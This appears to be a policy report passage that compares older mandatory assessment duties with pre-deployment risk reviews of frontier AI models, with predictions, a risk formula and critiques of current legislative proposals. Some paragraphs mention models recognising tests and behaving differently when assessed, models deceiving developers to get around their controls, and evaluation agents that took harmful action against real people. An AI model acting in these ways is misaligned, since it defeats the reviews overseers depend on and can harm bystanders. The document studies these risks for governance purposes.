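A government that cares about an issue is likely to write a strong duty and also to make different decisions, whether or not the duty has any effect. Suppose 10 governments care about rural areas and adapt 30% of their policies to them, while 10 others adapt 10%. Eight of the first group and two of the second pass a strong rural statute, which has no effect. The governments with a statute will adapt an average of 26% and those without one 14%. A researcher comparing these averages would credit the statute with a 12-point gap that it did not cause.

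McCubbins and colleagues would expect this problem, because in their theory procedures should reproduce the politics of the time when the law passed. Comparing one country before and after a statute only reduces the problem, since governments tend to pass a law when their interest in the subject is rising. Northern Ireland's minister proposed the Rural Needs Act after years of complaints about rural proofing, and those complaints might have improved decisions without the Act.

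The most useful cases are those where a duty's force did not come from the politicians who enacted it. American environmental law is the best example, because judges made the duty enforceable without any instruction from Congress. Public concern about pollution was high in the early 1970s and might have changed the agencies somewhat anyway, but it does not explain why they still move projects to avoid a full environmental impact statement decades later, under presidents who dislike the law.

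The petrol case avoids the problem in another way, because the administration began by wanting to abolish the lead limit and ended by tightening it. Ealing's council also gave up a plan it had wanted. In both cases the duty worked against the wishes of the people it bound. The Canadian programme on family violence and England's rural broadband grant are much weaker evidence, because officials there already had reasons to think about women or distance.

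Political will also affects enforcement. The gap between panels of American judges suggests that a right to sue is worth much more in front of a sympathetic court. Still, there is better evidence for giving outsiders the power to stop a decision before it becomes expensive to reverse than for any other feature in the table, though that evidence is moderate and rests heavily on one American law.

### What force costs

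The features that give a duty force also cause delay. The average environmental impact statement in 2022 took 4.2 years to prepare, by Liscow's calculation, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Re-interpreting US Law for Environmental Permitting* (2025). According to Legal Planet, lawsuits can lengthen the process almost without limit because an opponent can always argue that the agency could have studied something more. A group that simply wants to stop a project can therefore sue over the analysis, as can a group that has found a real flaw in it.

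Liscow (2025), in *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*, argues that the current permitting process gives narrow interests too much influence over the wider public, and that delay harms the environment when it holds up clean energy. He proposes a "green bargain" that would make approvals faster and cheaper while giving the public more say. Opponents sued over most of the large solar projects in one sample, which lends his argument some support.

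Duties with legal force also provoke backlash. In *Reconsidering NEPA*, Daniels, Follett and Salzman describe the Act as by far the most litigated American environmental statute and say that many administrations have tried to weaken it. *Reforming Environmental Litigation*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, lists two rounds of limits before the 2025 cutback. A 2021 law limited the analysis of alternatives to 200 pages and required a decision within 90 days of the final statement, and the 2023 law added deadlines for the whole review. At almost the same time, the White House's environmental council added new requirements on climate and environmental justice.

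British ministers attacked equality assessments after losing cases in court, and the European Commission began skipping assessments that the Board could have rejected. Rural proofing, by contrast, rarely obstructs anyone, so ministers have no reason to repeal it. Shortall and Sherry observe that whenever a review finds that rural proofing is not working, officials revise the training and the forms and relaunch it.

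Reviewers inside government are faster than courts. OIRA usually takes weeks, while a lawsuit over a large project often takes about two years. But in 2025 the Commission's leaders could avoid review by their own Board by calling a proposal urgent, which would not get an American agency out of review by a federal judge.

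## What the record predicts for frontier model risk assessments

The older duties support six predictions about pre-deployment risk assessments of frontier models. The table gives a confidence level for each prediction and an observation by the end of 2029 that would refute it. The percentages are rough judgements, because most of the evidence comes from public bodies and the AI cases since 2025 are few and well known.

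| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments will often change a model's safeguards, access or timing, and will rarely lead to refusal | 80% | More than one in ten assessed models stay unreleased for over six months because of the assessment, or fewer than a quarter show any change |
| Most changes will come before the developer files its assessment | 70% | Assessors with inside access record the date of each change, and most came after filing |
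| Reports will get longer, and forecasts will become vaguer where nobody audits them | 65% | Unaudited reports from 2029 are no longer than those from 2026, or contain a larger share of checkable forecasts |
| Where no reviewer can stop a release, assessments will drift into box-ticking | 60% | Developers that face only disclosure rules still report delays and restrictions caused by their own tests as often as in 2025 and 2026 |
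| Governments will exempt or hurry releases that they consider urgent, or whose developers they favour | 80% for urgency, 50% for favouritism | A public log shows few waivers, spread evenly among developers |
| A review that holds up a major release will lose some of its powers within two years | 55% | A reviewer blocks a major release for three months or more and has the same powers two years later |

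### The record behind the predictions

Officials have rarely refused a proposal when they could revise it instead, so reviews of frontier models will probably lead to added safeguards more often than refusals. In environmental statements, American agencies altered mitigation plans about twice as often as they chose a new preferred option, and the White House lets most rules through with changes. The forced withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was brief and ended with a new classifier. Developers also have a financial reason to accept changes, since they have already paid for training by the time of review and a filter costs far less than abandoning the model. The prediction would fail if models became so dangerous that no available safeguard satisfied a reviewer.

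Developers have plenty of time to make changes before they file anything. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies typically test and revise a new model internally for weeks or months, and that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. American land-use plans also changed mostly before the public saw a draft. But a developer can change a model after finishing the report much more easily than a highway agency can move a road, so more of the changes to AI models may come after the report.

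Outsiders would struggle to see early changes in any case. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The main aim is to check how companies use models internally, but the evaluators could also date each change and see what prompted it. They might also notice if a developer avoided a new assessment by releasing a series of modest updates, each too small to trigger one, much as American agencies have split projects so that no piece looked significant.

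American environmental statements grew to hundreds of pages, and nearly half of the predictions collected in a British audit could not be tested. Assessments of AI models have an advantage because developers publish many numerical test scores. But a score such as "the model completed 14 of 20 hacking tasks" only measures the model on the day of the test. "Our safeguards make serious misuse unlikely" is a forecast, but it is too vague for anyone to prove wrong. A developer could make it checkable by predicting that fewer than ten users will get past the weapons filter in the six months after release, and by having an outside auditor publish the count. California's fines for breaking a published framework discourage developers from making such specific promises.

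Anthropic (2026) has proposed a rule requiring developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and an independent evaluator to publish a review of it, including any disagreement with its main claims. The review would come close to a forecast audit if the evaluator also checked the previous report against what had happened since.

Rural proofing, Berlin's gender check and parts of Canada's questionnaire on automated systems became routine paperwork when the only check was whether someone had filled in the form. AI developers have more reason than most officials to use the results of their assessments, because they could lose customers and damage their reputation. Britain also provides some evidence against the prediction that release reviews will become box-ticking. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the UK's AI Security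 Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, although it has no legal power to demand access. The institute relies on developers' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its access has been under threat. Any drift into box-ticking would probably be slow. Canada's justice department had specialists in gender analysis for years before its work in that area became impossible to trace.

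Leaders have often found exemptions from required assessments that delayed something they wanted. In 1973, after environmental lawsuits had held up the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline, Congress ordered it to go ahead without further review under NEPA. In 2025 the European Commission skipped impact assessments for some of its most contested proposals. A government would have a good argument for urgently releasing a model that helps defend hospitals and banks against hackers.

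Favouritism is harder to predict and to prove. In *Check Before Launch* (2026), a memo for the think-tank Third Way, Sexton asks whether officials would have acted as harshly over a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities to Fable 5. Nobody outside government can answer that, because officials have not published the standard they applied. Mingyan Liu points out in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The government has also published no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get models early.

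The prediction about lost powers is the least certain. Congress exempted the Alaska pipeline within four years of passing NEPA, but the law kept most of its force for half a century. Frontier developers are few and rich, and can concentrate their lobbying on one reviewer, but growing public concern about AI may make politicians reluctant to be seen weakening a safety check.

### Detection and response

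An assessment averts a harm only if it detects the danger and somebody then acts on the finding:

chance of averting a harm = chance that the assessment detects it × chance that detection changes the decision

Suppose an assessment has a 0.6 chance of detecting that a model would help a novice make a weapon, and the developer acts on half of such findings. The chance of averting the harm is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A reviewer with the power to stop the release might raise the share of findings acted on to 0.9, and the chance of averting the harm to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If better tests instead caught 0.9 of the dangers and the developer still acted on half, the chance would be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

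Khan (2026) draws the same distinction in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. She separates a "detection layer" of audits and disclosure from a "consequence layer" that determines what happens to a developer that fails to meet its obligations. Most of the evidence from the older duties concerns the response to a finding, and there is much less on detection because forecast audits are rare.

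The chances of detection and response are also linked, because a company has a reason not to look hard for dangers that could block a release. If a power to stop releases raised the chance of a response to 0.9, but made developers test so half-heartedly that the chance of detection fell to 0.3, the chance of averting the harm would be 0.27, slightly below the 0.30 without the power. The power helps only if the chance of detection stays above one in three (0.30 ÷ 0.9). This is a strong reason for someone other than the developer to do at least some of the testing.

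The formula also leaves out false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the tests catch 6 of them but also wrongly flag 5% of the 990 safe ones, or about 50 models. Only 6 of the 56 alarms, or 11%, are real. Officials who see that most alarms are false will start to overrule them, which will lower the chance that a correct alarm changes the decision. If Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 affair is right, the largest intervention so far was close to a false alarm.

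### Where the comparison fails

Frontier models differ from the older subjects of assessment in some ways that should make review work better than the record suggests. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, whereas American agencies make tens of thousands of environmental decisions a year. A reviewer could assign a permanent team to each developer and learn how that developer works.

Competition reduces that advantage. A developer that waits a month may lose customers to a rival, a risk that a highway agency doesn't face even if it waits a year. OpenAI's framework already lets the company relax its requirements in response to a less careful rival, so one developer outside the system could make the others less cautious. One careless highway agency could not have that effect on other agencies.

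The limited preview of GPT-5.6 delayed general access by less than a fortnight, while an environmental impact statement usually takes years. A review that takes weeks costs less and should cause less resentment, but it leaves outsiders almost no time to object. A court as slow as the one in the Mid Ulster case would be ruling on a model that its developer had already replaced several times.

Some faults may also take longer to appear than a short review allows. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), argues that more capable models start to have problems that are hard to bring out in short tests, such as those involving swarms of agents or very long tasks. It suggests a minimum test period that might start at 10 days and rise to 90.

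A finished road stays where it is, but a developer can alter or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Suppose the assessment before release has a 0.30 chance of averting a harm, and monitoring after release would catch 40% of the missed dangers before they did damage. The combined chance is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it, so the chance stays near 0.30. An equally capable open-weight model therefore needs a stricter check before release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases as one of ten gaps in the country's rules.

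Monitoring after release matters for hosted models too. The White House announced that it intended to test frontier models before release. In *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight*, the research group Data & Society objected to relying on a single laboratory checkpoint and called for audits and monitoring throughout a system's life. It also criticised a reported plan to limit a working group on oversight to government and industry, which would exclude independent researchers and people affected by AI systems.

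Other differences make the older record look too optimistic. The percentage of decisions that assessments changed means little when the harms that matter are rare and severe. Suppose 200 models reach release and two of them could cause a disaster. A review that improved the safeguards on 120 models but missed those two would have a change rate of 60% without averting a disaster, while one that changed only the two dangerous releases would avert it with a change rate of 1%.

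A track record might not distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one for years. If each release has a 2% chance of being dangerous, there is a 36% chance that none of 50 releases will be dangerous (0.98^50), and both reviewers would then have the same record. A government could measure detection directly by planting hidden faults in models and counting how often assessors find them.

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had already found that the cars polluted much more on the road. The environmental and rural duties offer no experience with this problem, because wetlands and bus routes cannot respond to being assessed. A model could learn during training to recognise tests, without anyone programming it to, and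 its good results would then make the assessment seem more likely to detect problems than it is.

Anthropic's framework would require developers to tell the government when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The reports would help show how often such deception happens, but would include only the cases developers noticed.

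The hardest difference to fix is that some harms now occur before any release decision. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute warned of risks "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". A review tied to public release cannot prevent a harm that happens before the review, however good its tests are.

Testing an AI model can itself cause harm, which environmental surveys seldom do. In August the AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. It had given the agents internet access, as a real attacker would have. The Institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring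 tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, and by 1 October it could resume most of the work.

One remedy is to move the check earlier. Under annawang's proposal, a developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each saved version of a powerful new model. The developer's staff could use that version only for safety testing until a waiting period had passed. In an emergency, the auditor could waive the wait for one named version and one specific incident, and a public body would confirm or revoke the waiver. That is much narrower than the European Commission's exemption for urgency, which can cover a "political context". If governments adopted such a clause, researchers could test the prediction about exemptions by checking whether the named incidents became less specific over time.

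### What the predictions mean for current proposals

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a mandatory evaluation before the public release of the most capable models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, would conduct the evaluation once it had enough staff and expertise. It could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

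The duty to publish a response makes this requirement stronger than rural proofing, because a company that gives reasons for rejecting a finding has done more than fill in a form. But nobody can force the company to change its decision, and Khan concludes that the "mandatory" requirement is close to advisory in practice. She accepts that disclosure and later liability are workable for most risks, but they would come too late in a biological attack.

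The deadline is a bigger weakness. Suppose CAISI's evaluations would avert 30% of the harms if it finished them all. If it finishes only 70% of them, that share falls to 21%, assuming the unfinished evaluations cover models no more dangerous than the rest. If it finishes only half of its evaluations of dangerous models, because the most capable models take longest to test, the share falls to 15%. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year, and a draft House bill would raise it to about $100 million. Even then, Khan expects the main constraint to be the cost of scarce experts, whom industry also wants.

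Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a time-limited extension, as already happens in the White House's review of rules and in European data protection consultations. The review period should also start only when the evaluators have full access, because otherwise a developer could gain from handing over its model late. Anthropic's framework has a similar safeguard that would let an agency act against a developer whose independent evaluator had not had enough time or access.

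OpenAI argues that its approach avoids giving one government office control over all releases, and lets developers release models in stages and learn from use. The company is proposing rules for itself and has an interest in keeping the final decision. Still, a compulsory evaluation with published findings would go further than the present American order, under which developers submit their models voluntarily and the public does not see the results.

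Sexton wants a model that fails its review to stay off the market. Under Third Way's plan, decisions to block a release would be temporary and reversible where possible, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get models first. The plan would make a review's findings more likely to change the release decision. The record suggests that most developers would add safeguards to a blocked model and resubmit it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The plan is also more exposed to favouritism and backlash. Sexton acknowledges that giving the executive branch the power to block releases could let a White House use it for reasons other than safety, and that government reviewers can take years to decide.

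His alternative is to license private auditors, known as Independent Verification Organizations. Developers would pay them, and Sexton warns that this could turn them into rubber stamps if the system is badly designed. New York's hiring law, under which employers also choose and pay the auditor, is not a reassuring precedent. Anthropic calls a related problem "evaluator shopping" and suggests that an agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Khan doubts that a private auditing industry is necessary with so few companies to assess. Government staff could probably start sooner and would be easier to keep independent.

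The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, would use these private auditors. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But, as Sexton points out, the bill does not require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. In terms of the formula, the bill would improve the response to a danger someone has noticed, but it would not guarantee that anyone looks for the danger in time.

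Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have been working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also require developers to design products to prevent catastrophes. A company could challenge a block in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should test the models.

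Anthropic's framework of June left several options open, including fines, a ban on releasing further models and restrictions on models already in use. Its safeguards against overreach include requiring the agency to go to court and limiting it to a fixed list of violations. By October the company was circulating a draft bill with a much higher bar. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington could halt a model only for an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. A judge is harder for a president to influence than a commerce secretary is. But the "imminent" requirement could exclude a model that would help a determined group build a weapon over the next year, the kind of danger developers' own tests look for.

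The Senate draft and Anthropic's framework both describe how a developer could appeal a decision to block a release. Neither, as described so far, gives outsiders a right to challenge a release. American environmental law got much of its force from such a right, but the right also led to delay and padded documents. A narrower right might suit AI better. For example, outsiders could claim in court that a developer had skipped a required test, and the court could hear the claim within two weeks without judging whether the model was safe.

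The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published on 4 December, would require independent testing before anyone uses or deploys a dangerous system, and would ban the most dangerous systems. Because it covers use as well as release, it addresses harm during development. It is also the proposal most likely to provoke the kind of backlash that followed strong environmental and equality duties.

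Britain's AI Security Institute is a respected testing body without legal powers. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee say that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor action when the government and a company disagree about safety. They want ministers to be able to halt a deployment. The institute says it is not seeking to mandate requirements and would rather develop good practice with the industry. That may protect the goodwill on which its access depends, but it leaves each developer to decide whether to respond to its findings.

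### Replies from supporters of disclosure and opponents of review

Supporters of disclosure can accept most of the predictions and still oppose, for now, a power to stop releases. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, describes a dilemma in which rules made too early may entrench the wrong policies, while rules made too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. It describes California's law as a first step towards resolving this dilemma and says it should not be the last, so its disagreement with Sexton is largely about timing. Khan also thinks published frameworks and reports are the easiest part of OpenAI's plan to put into practice, because developers and states already have templates.

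The record only partly supports this argument. Northern Ireland's compulsory returns produced almost no evidence of their effect, because nobody has to record what changed. California could avoid that mistake by requiring developers to add a paragraph to each report saying what they changed because of their tests, when, and what they would otherwise have done. Regulators would also need to see unredacted reports. Khan notes that a developer could withhold almost anything under the exceptions for security and trade secrets in OpenAI's plan.

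Some opponents of new rules doubt the need for a general review. Ben Lorica, who is cautious about regulation and considers an AI catastrophe unlikely, would by default apply existing laws to AI within each industry (*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, 2026). That approach works well for a lending tool or a medical device, where a regulator already understands the product and has the power to act. It works less well for a general model that helps someone attack a hospital, because no single industry's regulator is responsible for the model.

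Lorica also asks who would set the criteria for using a model to develop its successor, and who would decide that it was safe enough. Reviewers have faced that problem before, because the choice of discount rate can decide whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test. A threshold for dangerous hacking ability will leave similar room for choice. Publishing the criteria in advance would limit that discretion, even if the tests stayed secret.

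Opponents can also cite the economic studies that found no significant general effect of regulatory analysis, and the years that environmental lawsuits add to projects. The direct cost of reviewing models is a weak objection, but delay could cost much more. If CAISI spent $100 million a year on 20 reviews, each would cost $5 million, a little less than the Department of Energy's average environmental impact statement.

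Suppose a review delays each release at a cost of $50 million to the developer and its customers, and has a 0.54 chance of averting a harm. If the harm would cost $1 billion, the review pays for itself only if more than about one release in 11 would cause it. If the harm would cost $100 billion, one in 1,080 is enough. If the reviewer cannot stop a release, the chance of averting the harm falls to 0.30, and the figures become one in six and one in 600. In this example, the power to stop a release changes the break-even point by less than a factor of two, while raising the harm from $1 billion to $100 billion changes it a hundredfold. People who disagree about mandatory review may therefore disagree mostly about how likely and how large a catastrophe would be, which the record of older assessments cannot settle.
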